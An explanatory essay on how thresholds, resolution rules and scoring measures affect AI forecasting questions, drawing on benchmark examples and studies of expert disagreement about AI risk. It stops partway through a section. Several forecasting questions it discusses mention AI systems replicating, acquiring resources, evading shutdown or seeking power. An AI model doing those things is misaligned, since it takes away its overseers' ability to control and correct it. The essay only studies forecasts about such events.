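# How thresholds and resolution rules affect what AI capability forecasts can tell us

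## The parts of a forecasting question about AI

A forecasting question about artificial intelligence (AI) asks about the technology's future and specifies a deadline and a way of deciding the answer. A typical one asks whether any AI system will score above 80% on some test by 31 December. People reply with probabilities, and after the deadline somebody checks what happened and scores the replies. These narrow questions stand in for broader ones, such as "How capable will AI be in two years?", which may be what most people want to know but which nobody can score. What we can learn from the forecasts therefore depends a good deal on how the narrow question is written.

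The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, include a test that they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say, with no room for argument, whether the event happened. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that has trouble passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" It is unclear how anyone would tell a goal the creators supplied from one they didn't.

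### One question taken apart

Manifold, a site where users bet play money on predictions, has a real version of the 80% question, *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. FrontierMath consists of several hundred original mathematics problems, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve.

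The question's quantity is average accuracy on FrontierMath. Its threshold is 80.0%, which the quantity must exceed for the answer to be Yes. The deadline is midnight Pacific time on 1 January 2027. The deciding source can be any credible report, such as a blog post, preprint or paper, and the question's creator judges whether a result is valid. The resolution criteria are the written rules that set all of this. The resolution is the official decision on the answer, so forecasters say a question "resolves" Yes or No.

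Small differences in wording can change the answer to a question. The deadline in this question applies to when the score is reported rather than when it is achieved, so if a model reached 81% in late December and its makers published the result in January, the answer would still be No.

The question covers only the original FrontierMath, which a February 2026 clarification defines as the three base tiers of problems, excluding the harder fourth tier added later. Obvious cheating, such as training a model on the test problems, disqualifies a result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, released a new version to deal with errors in 42% of the problems. The Manifold criteria exclude new tiers and new problems but have no rule for corrected ones, so the question's creator has to decide how to treat them.

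A fuller example is Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, about a benchmark of research and engineering bottlenecks. It counts any AI system that works within realistic limits, including that the computing may not cost more than paying people to do the same work equally well. Systems may browse the web, but they may not produce several answers and have the grader pick the best, because human engineers can't see the grading while they work. If OpenAI changes the tasks, the latest official version counts. A model released in 2026 but tested after the year ends may also count, at the discretion of the forecaster Eli Lifland, who is the named judge.

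Another author could decide nearly all of these points differently. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, again about FrontierMath, sets no limit on computing. Two questions could therefore share a benchmark, a threshold and a deadline even if only one requires AI to reach the threshold at a reasonable cost.

Some forecasting questions close without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but one of the question's key assumptions has failed. In both cases, nobody gets a score for the question.

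### Yes or no, how much, when

Forecasting questions about FrontierMath have taken all the common forms. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* was a yes/no question that drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was a numeric question, which forecasters answer with a probability distribution over values instead of a single probability. Its 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%.

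A numeric forecast implies answers to yes/no questions about the same score. That crowd gave a 25% chance to a score above 78.5%, so the same people, if consistent, would have given a little under 25% to a yes/no question with its threshold at 80%, and about even odds to one at 66%. But nobody can tell from a single yes/no forecast, such as a 20% chance of passing 80%, whether the forecaster expects a score of 75% or 40%.

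A date question has a fixed threshold, and forecasters predict when a system will cross it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) is a date question about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark of visual puzzles. A distribution over dates gives the probability that a system will cross the threshold by any given deadline, just as a distribution over scores gives the probability that it will reach any given threshold.

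Some sites divide the range into bands instead. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) offers seven, from "less than 40.0%" up to "75.0% or more", and forecasters split their probability among them. A site also creates bands informally when it runs near-identical questions with different thresholds. At one point in 2026, traders on Manifold gave 45% to the FrontierMath question with the 80% threshold and 35% to a similar question with an 85% threshold, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* Those prices imply about a 10% chance that the year's best score would land between the two thresholds.

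### Where a benchmark score comes from

On FrontierMath, the model works on one problem at a time. It can reason at length and run Python code, and it must submit a short program that returns the answer. Epoch AI demands an answer once the model has used 660,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and stops the attempt at 1,000,000. The score is the share of problems the model gets right, with a missing answer counted as wrong. Epoch AI normally reports results on the problems it keeps private, which are 285 of the 295 in the base tiers, so "above 80%" on the new version means at least 229 correct answers.

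The record, or state of the art, is the best score any system has achieved on a benchmark. It depends on who measured and how. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the choices that differ between testers: the wording of the instructions, the software environment, the grading method, and the "scaffold", the program that runs the model and gives it tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

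Chance also affects whether a model passes a threshold. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Epoch AI tested one model with different instructions and settings and got averages from 74% to 80%. Repeat runs with nothing changed varied by about as much, so a model that usually scores just below a threshold can pass it by luck. For this reason, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on that benchmark. Even so, its average for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 55%, while the model's maker, Anthropic, had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot say which ones, because testers often don't report them.

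The record score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, depends on where and when it is read. The Good Judgment Open question uses a dashboard kept by the Center for AI Safety, read at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 18 December. In early February 2026 the record on that dashboard was 38.3%. In the same month Anthropic (2026) reported 53.1% for its model Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, which it later lowered to 53.0% after a better search for cheating found three more cases. Both figures could be correct. Tools alone can account for several points. A summary of Anthropic's results under the title *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the later Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code.

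Refusals also complicate the scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model declined to answer 9% of the exam's questions when the outside firm Artificial Analysis tested it, and still scored 53%. The article calls this the highest score yet recorded, though it is lower than either of Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. To do well on such a question, a forecaster has to predict the number the named source will report, which depends partly on how that source measures, so the forecast is only indirectly about the model's ability.

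### Scoring the forecast

The usual score for a yes/no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is Yes and 0.81 if it is No. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) gave models until the middle of May 2025. The community put the chance at 18% and the question resolved No, so the forecast scored 0.18², or about 0.03.

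Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that a Yes is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying 80%, 0.17 by saying 90%, and nearly 0.20 by saying 99%. Understating their confidence would also worsen their expected score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls scoring rules with this property "proper". Metaculus ranks its users by a different proper rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

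For numeric questions, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score by averaging it over every possible threshold in the question's range.

A single score shows very little about a forecaster, since a 90% forecast should miss one time in ten. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question yields only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a sound 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. Writing that many questions takes a lot of work, because each one needs careful criteria.

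### Who asks such questions

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Nobody stakes money, although some tournaments pay prizes. Manifold is a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the probability. Its traders use play money, and users write questions and often decide the answers themselves. For example, the criteria for *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* allow the question to resolve to the creator's own degree of belief. On Polymarket, traders stake real money. Hypermind, a French company, runs forecasting contests with cash prizes.

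Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research. The term "superforecaster" also comes from that research and means a generalist who was unusually accurate in past tournaments.

Research panels choose their forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with experts and superforecasters. It now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Open surveys let anyone take part. The one in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, made with the group AI Digest, asks for predictions of benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Manifold's question on OpenAI-Proof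 Q&A copies one of that survey's items.

### Accurate but uninformative forecasts

Scoring rules reward accuracy, and it is easy to be accurate on an easy question. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 50% and the question is whether it will be above 5% at the end of the year. A forecaster who answers 99% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but nobody will learn anything about AI from the forecast.

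A harder threshold does not remove the problem, because people can also disagree about what a benchmark score means. High-level machine intelligence is roughly the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected it before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone who predicts equally fast gains may still expect it later, because they think benchmarks are a weak guide to how close it is. Two people could both give 70% to the FrontierMath question, both receive a score of 0.09 when it resolved Yes, and still disagree about the future of AI.

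## What makes a question informative

To be worth asking, a question needs an uncertain answer that bears on something larger people want to know, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. A coin flip is as uncertain as a yes/no question can be, but nobody would learn anything about AI from the result. If the aim is to settle an argument, the answer also has to bring two people's views closer together, which it may not do even when both find it relevant. People often confuse uncertainty, relevance and the power to settle arguments, but each has its own measure, and a question can score high on one and zero on the others.

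### Uncertainty about the answer

Entropy measures how unsure a forecaster is of an answer. For a yes/no question to which the forecaster gives probability *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the most possible. A forecast of 20% has 0.72 bits, and a forecast of 1% or 99% has only 0.08. The question of whether a benchmark record now at 50% will be above 5% in December has almost no entropy for anyone who follows the benchmark.

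On average, the answer to a question can't reduce someone's uncertainty about another matter by more than the question's entropy. Entropy is low when the answer is almost certain, which is one reason to avoid thresholds that AI systems are almost sure to pass or almost sure to miss. But high entropy doesn't guarantee that a question is informative. People learn nothing about AI from the result of a fair coin flip, even though it has as much entropy as a yes-or-no question can have.

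### Relevance to a larger question

Call the larger question *U* and the narrower one *C*. The mutual information between them is the amount by which learning the answer to *C* would reduce the entropy of *U*, on average:

*I*(*U*; *C*) = *H*(P(*U*)) − [P(*C*) × *H*(P(*U*|*C*)) + P(not *C*) × *H*(P(*U*|not *C*))]

P(*U*|*C*) is the probability the forecaster would give *U* after learning that *C* resolved Yes. If *C* is a coin flip, its result doesn't change the forecaster's probability for *U*, so the mutual information is zero.

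Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give an example with realistic numbers in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Someone thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They also think a question that resolves sooner has a 20% chance of resolving Yes. A Yes would lower their catastrophe forecast to 6.2%, and a No would raise it to 29.7%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, as it must be if the person's forecasts are consistent.

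| | Chance of this answer | Forecast of catastrophe | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.811 |
| After a Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 |
| After a No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 |

The average entropy after the answer is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or 0.769 bits, so the question provides about 0.042 bits of information on average, or 5% of the possible 0.811. The more likely answer, No, would leave this person a little less sure than before.

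Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure the value of information (VOI) and define it by another route. They start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare an old forecast *p* with a new one *q*:

KL(*q*‖*p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is how much better a forecaster would expect to do by switching from *p* to *q*, if *q* is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. VOI is the average of this gain over the two possible answers:

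VOI = P(*C*) × KL(P(*U*|*C*)‖P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U*|not *C*)‖P(*U*))

In the example, the divergence is 0.178 bits after a Yes and 0.008 bits after a No. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.042 bits again, because VOI and mutual information are the same quantity. The VOI figures that Rosenberg and colleagues publish look smaller because they use base-10 logarithms. In base 10, this question's VOI would be about 0.013.

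VOI values mean little alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues also report each one as a percentage of the maximum. The maximum is the VOI of a perfect question, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. It equals the entropy of the person's current forecast, so it is about 70 times larger for someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance than for someone who gives it 0.1% and is already nearly sure it won't happen.

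VOI also depends on how likely each answer is. A question about a disaster that would multiply someone's forecast tenfold has low VOI if they think the disaster has almost no chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately, since a government looking for warning signs may care about them anyway.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that the plain distance between an old forecast and a new one, in percentage points, does not match the value of information in any decision problem. KL divergence matches it in some decision problem, and so does squared distance, which corresponds to the Brier score.

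The choice between KL divergence and squared distance hardly matters for the person at 25%, for whom the question is worth 5.2% of the maximum by the first measure and 4.7% by the second. It matters a great deal for people who start near zero. In Rosenberg and colleagues' matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% after a Yes (again a 20% chance) or 0.41% after a No. That question is worth about 9% of the maximum by KL divergence but only 1.4% by squared distance. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Readers who disagree have reason to give the sceptics' percentages less weight.

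### Whether an answer would bring two people together

The value of discrimination (VOD) is the amount by which two people can expect their disagreement about *U* to shrink once they learn the answer to *C*. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* by taking the KL divergence in both directions:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*‖*b*) + KL(*b*‖*a*)

VOD = *D* now − [*w* × *D* after a Yes + (1 − *w*) × *D* after a No]

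The weight *w* is the geometric mean of the two people's odds that *C* resolves Yes, converted back into a probability. *C* is a "convergent crux" if its VOD is positive and a "divergent crux" if its VOD is negative, in which case the answer would probably increase the two people's disagreement.

In an invented example, Alice gives AI-caused extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. They agree that extinction is very likely (90%) if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they learn whether the growth happened, they will nearly agree about extinction, so the question of whether it will happen gets 99.3% of the maximum VOD.

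Nearly all of Alice and Bob's dispute is about whether the growth will happen. The formula implies that *C* can have a positive VOD only if two people give it different probabilities. Each person's present forecast is the average of the forecasts they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. When both use the same weights, any narrowing of their disagreement after one answer comes with at least as much widening after the other. So a question on which two people make the same forecast may teach both of them something, but they can't expect it to reduce their disagreement.

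### Sceptics and worried experts look for a test

Rosenberg and colleagues applied both measures to a real dispute in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, mostly AI safety researchers. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

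The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their forecasts of catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of a Yes and their forecast of catastrophe after a Yes. The researchers then calculated the forecast after a No, since the two forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of Yes and No, must average to the present forecast.

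Forecasts changed little during the debate. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Several participants who changed their forecasts attributed this to outside events.

The table gives group medians for some of the questions. The last column shows the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and a minus sign means the pair would expect to disagree more.

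| Question (by 2030) | Chance of Yes: concerned / sceptics | VOI, % of maximum: concerned / sceptics | VOD, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35 / 0.90 | 5.35 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 2.43 / 0.00 | −10.33 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43 / 1.15 | 0.57 |
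| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 0.48 / 0.00 | −1.01 |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 0.29 / 0.00 | −1.64 |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.74 |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% / 10% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 |

The question that best narrowed the disagreement asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its ten-minute or one-hour version, the question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

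In the median pair on this question, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If the question resolved Yes, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, so the gap between them would grow from about 23 points to 30. If it resolved No, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19 points. Their combined chance of a Yes is 22%, so the gap is much more likely to narrow.

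The expected reduction in their disagreement is 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the gaps directly in points gives about 1.0. Either way, the two expect to converge mainly because Yael would become less worried if years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing.

The capability milestones were much less informative. The coding question had high entropy, about 0.9 bits for both groups, but its answer was irrelevant to the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe. The mathematics question named the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on the Hilbert and Millennium Prize lists. Participants' forecasts implied that a Yes would make the median concerned participant slightly less worried and leave the median sceptic's view unchanged.

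Six questions, including the one on US growth, had no informational value for the median member of either group. Participants' short explanations suggest several reasons. Some saw no link between growth and catastrophe, and some thought 4% growth was too ordinary to be a signal. One said large gains from AI could be reassuring, because they would suggest AI was controlled enough to be useful, or worrying, because they would mean it was more capable.

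Wording could also make a question on a relevant topic uninformative. Both groups cared whether AI systems would seek power and resources as a step towards other goals, and the METR question is partly about that. But a question asking for four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behaviour scored zero. One participant thought the behaviour would be easy to demonstrate, and another said the result would depend entirely on who judged the examples.

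For both the sceptics and the concerned participants, the most informative question resolving before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed their minds. This is also why the question about those researchers was so divisive. The researchers most likely won't halve their estimates, which would make the concerned participants more worried but leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

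A single question resolving by 2030 could hardly have been much more informative for the sceptics. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever being persuaded to raise that estimate above 1%. The forecast period also continues for 70 years after 2030.

### Questions built from interviews

The participants in that project looked for questions that would matter to the two groups. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether a systematic procedure could produce more informative questions than forecasting sites already had. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change that probability.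 The researchers offered $1,000 for interviews that led to the most valuable questions.

A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how much each one would raise or lower the probability of the final outcome. The team turned the events into 75 questions with full resolution criteria, adjusting thresholds where a Yes or a No looked too certain. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The team used those quick forecasts, along with ratings from colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views, to choose a smaller set of questions for forecasts that would take about 20 minutes each.

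The final comparison set 13 questions from the interviews against ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (*p* = .025, so a difference this large would be unlikely by chance). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the result was not statistically significant.

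The table shows some of the scores as average percentages of the maximum VOI. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, each of whom saw a random selection of the questions.

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths and the world's response is ineffective (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
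| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor (before 2030) | Platforms | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (before 2040) | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |

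The last row again shows that how informative a question is depends on the forecaster. The question about human-level intelligence is a capability milestone and is popular on Metaculus. It was almost uninformative to the superforecasters but about 30 times as informative to the experts, who rated it above every 2030 question they saw. The questions that scored highest among the superforecasters were about concrete harm.

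Several answers together can change a forecast more than one answer can. Seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four of their top questions. Their average forecast of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four bad events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times its current level if none did. Rosenberg and colleagues have no such figures for their cruxes, so we can't tell from the 5% for the METR question how much of the disagreement a whole set of questions could settle.

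### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend on very few people. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% score for the question about AI cutting people off from money and voting. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so the question scores 25% of their maximum. The other seven forecasters' scores average about 0.5%. That is still higher than any of the popular questions, but the table's ranking is fragile, and McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants and found that only a handful of rankings were robust.

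The ninefold advantage comes from a test of interviewing and filtering combined, so it can't show how good an average interview question would be. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had already done well in a quick first round, whereas the popular questions qualified by their number of users. The same eight superforecasters also supplied many of the ratings in both the first round and the comparison.

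Another defence of people who write questions for forecasting sites comes from McCaslin and colleagues themselves. Popular questions are often about events that matter in their own right, and the sites were not trying to find indicators of extinction, so it would be surprising if their questions did as well as ones that experts designed for that purpose. The result is better evidence that deliberate design helps than that the popular questions are bad.

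The forecasts behind value of information (VOI) are harder to check than ordinary ones. Nobody yet knows whether people can reliably predict how they would change their minds, and some evidence suggests they can't. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about "escalating warning shots", two AI-caused disasters of increasing size. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant predicted that their estimate would rise to 37% after such events. When participants spent about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

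Similarly, concerned participants often said that new AI regulation would hardly affect their forecasts, but during the same eight weeks, three of them lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

Disasters are especially hard to interpret because they would reveal danger but might also provoke a strong response. When members of the *Conditional Trees* team posted a summary on a forum (Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a reader asked why the experts expected a warning shot to mean more risk. One of the researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might expect a weaker response to AI restricting people's rights than to AI killing them. If so, the same person could raise their forecast of risk in response to one question about a "warning shot" and lower it in response to another.

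Finally, every score depends on the choice of larger question. Both teams chose catastrophe or extinction by 2100, and a different choice could change the ranking. The choice also affects how much sceptics and concerned participants disagree. Their median forecasts were close, at 30% and 40% respectively, for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

The coding and mathematics milestones might be among the best questions available for predicting how capable AI will be in two years, but neither team measured how useful they are for that purpose. In its summary of the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that forecasts of when AI will reach certain scores may become better cruxes as benchmarks improve, even for the dispute about catastrophe.

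## Where the threshold is placed

A yes/no forecast gives only the share of a forecaster's distribution that lies above the threshold. How much we learn from that number depends on where the threshold falls relative to what people expect.

### What a single threshold can show

Suppose forecaster A expects the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year to be about 55%, and forecaster B expects about 75%. Each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so each forecaster sees roughly a two-thirds chance that the score will land within 10 points of the number they expect. An observer who considers A and B equally likely to be right wants a question whose answer will help show which one is right.

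The last column of the table gives the mutual information between the answer and who is right. The maximum is 1 bit, which would mean the answer fully determines who is right.

| Threshold | A's chance of Yes | B's chance of Yes | Information about who is right (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93% | over 99.9% | 0.03 |
| 55% | 50% | 98% | 0.25 |
| 65% | 16% | 84% | 0.37 |
| 75% | 2% | 50% | 0.25 |
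| 90% | under 0.1% | 7% | 0.03 |

With the threshold at 65%, the observer gives a Yes a 50% chance, the average of the two forecasts, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the observer knew whether A or B was right, the entropy would be 0.63 bits. The observer can therefore expect to learn 0.37 bits from the answer about which forecaster is right. With the threshold at 40%, the two entropies are 0.21 and 0.18 bits, so the observer can expect to learn only about 0.03 bits.

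With a threshold of 65%, a Yes would lead the observer to raise the probability that B is right from 50% to 84%. With a threshold of 40%, a Yes is 97% likely and would raise that probability only to 52%. The forecasts are also less useful at 40%, because a reader who saw 93% and 99.9% would probably conclude that A and B agree, although their best guesses are 20 points apart.

Two people can also have the same best guess but differ in how sure they are. Suppose both expect 65%, one with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other with 15. If the threshold is 65%, both give a 50% chance of exceeding it. The answer is then as uncertain as it could be, but it carries no information about which of them is right. If the threshold is 75%, they give chances of 2% and 25%, and the answer carries 0.09 bits of information about who is right.

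### When even odds are the wrong target

Question writers often aim for a threshold that systems have an even chance of passing. Bosse and colleagues, for example, instruct their automatic question generator to write questions on which a reasonable forecast would be between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. For numerical questions, they tell it to pick the number with the highest uncertainty, even if it isn't a round one. They also require that two good forecasters could differ by at least 20 percentage points, which guards against questions on which everyone says 50%.

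These rules suit the generator's purpose of comparing forecasters. For someone who wants to learn about a larger question, a threshold that systems will probably miss can be better. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research is about to speed up sharply. The expected score is 90% if it does and 60% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both cases.

A question with a threshold of 60% has a 55% chance of resolving Yes, and one with a threshold of 80% has a 10% chance. The answer at 80% gives about three times as much information about whether the speed-up is happening (0.28 bits, compared with 0.09 at 60%). Half of the ordinary outcomes also pass 60%, so a Yes there would raise the probability of a speed-up only from 10% to 18%. A Yes at 80% would raise it to 80%, and a No would lower it to 2%.

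In the 2023 debate about catastrophe, both groups expected the best crux, whether AI could evade shutdown, to resolve No. Such questions usually do, so it takes many of them to check whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

### Several thresholds at once

Question writers can ask about several thresholds instead of relying on one. In the example of A and B, the answers at 55%, 65% and 75% together provide 0.45 bits of information about who is right, over nine-tenths of the 0.49 bits that the exact score would provide. But the thresholds have to be near the scores people expect. Thresholds of 20%, 30% and 40% would together provide no more information than the 40% threshold alone.

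Asking about several thresholds also lets readers check forecasts for consistency, since nobody should give a higher chance to passing 85% than to passing 80%. The difference between the probabilities for two neighbouring thresholds shows how likely a forecaster thinks the score is to land between them, as with the two FrontierMath prices on Manifold.

In January 2026, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) used pairs of thresholds for abilities that have no numerical score. In each of five areas, the forecaster named a task that they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that they put at about 20%. The last column shows the forecaster's own judgement on 13 August.

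| Area | Low threshold (80%) | High threshold (20%) | Passed by August? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Low only |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Organise a wedding for 100 | Low unclear, high no |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Neither, but low close |
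| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Low probably, high no |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Low yes, high arguable |

The forecaster concluded that the two video thresholds were too close together. Most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film might be in making four coherent minutes. If so, a system that can make four minutes will soon make ten, and the pair of questions is hardly better than a single one. Forecasts of 80% and 20% also imply a 60% chance that AI will end the year between the two thresholds, which is a lot for such a narrow gap.

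The spacing between thresholds is hard to judge without a scale. On a benchmark, 80% and 85% are clearly close, though the last five points may be the hardest. When the thresholds are tasks, judging the distance between them means forecasting which abilities will arrive together. The mathematics pair also shows that whether a threshold has been met can depend on which ability it was meant to test. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

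### Scoring every threshold

A numeric question amounts to a ladder with a rung at every value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) follows directly from this. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of *x* or less, and let *y* be the actual result. For each threshold *x*:

1. The forecast that the result will be at or below *x* is *F*(*x*).
2. The outcome is 1 if *y* ≤ *x* and 0 otherwise, written **1**[*y* ≤ *x*].
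3. The Brier score at that threshold is (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *x*])².

Averaging over a range from *a* to *b* gives

CRPS = 1/(*b* − *a*) × ∫ₐᵇ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

Statisticians often leave out the division. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) defines CRPS as the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds, so its units are those of the quantity being forecast. Honest forecasts give the best expected Brier score at each threshold, so they also give the best expected CRPS.

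If the benchmark score turns out to be 70%, forecaster A's Brier score is 0.71 at a threshold of 65%, because A gave only a 16% chance that the score would exceed it. A's Brier score is below 0.01 at a threshold of 40% and almost zero at 90%. Averaging the Brier score over all thresholds from 0 to 100% gives the CRPS, which is 0.099 for A and 0.033 for B. A forecaster who put all their probability on exactly 55% would have a CRPS of 0.15, which is the 15-point miss divided by the 100-point range. A's CRPS is lower, and therefore better, because A's forecast allowed for some uncertainty.

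Scoring the whole distribution can reverse conclusions about who forecasts well. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models reports on simulated worlds from the strategy game Freeciv and asked them to predict quantities such as a civilisation's treasury. The models gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 10th to the 90th.

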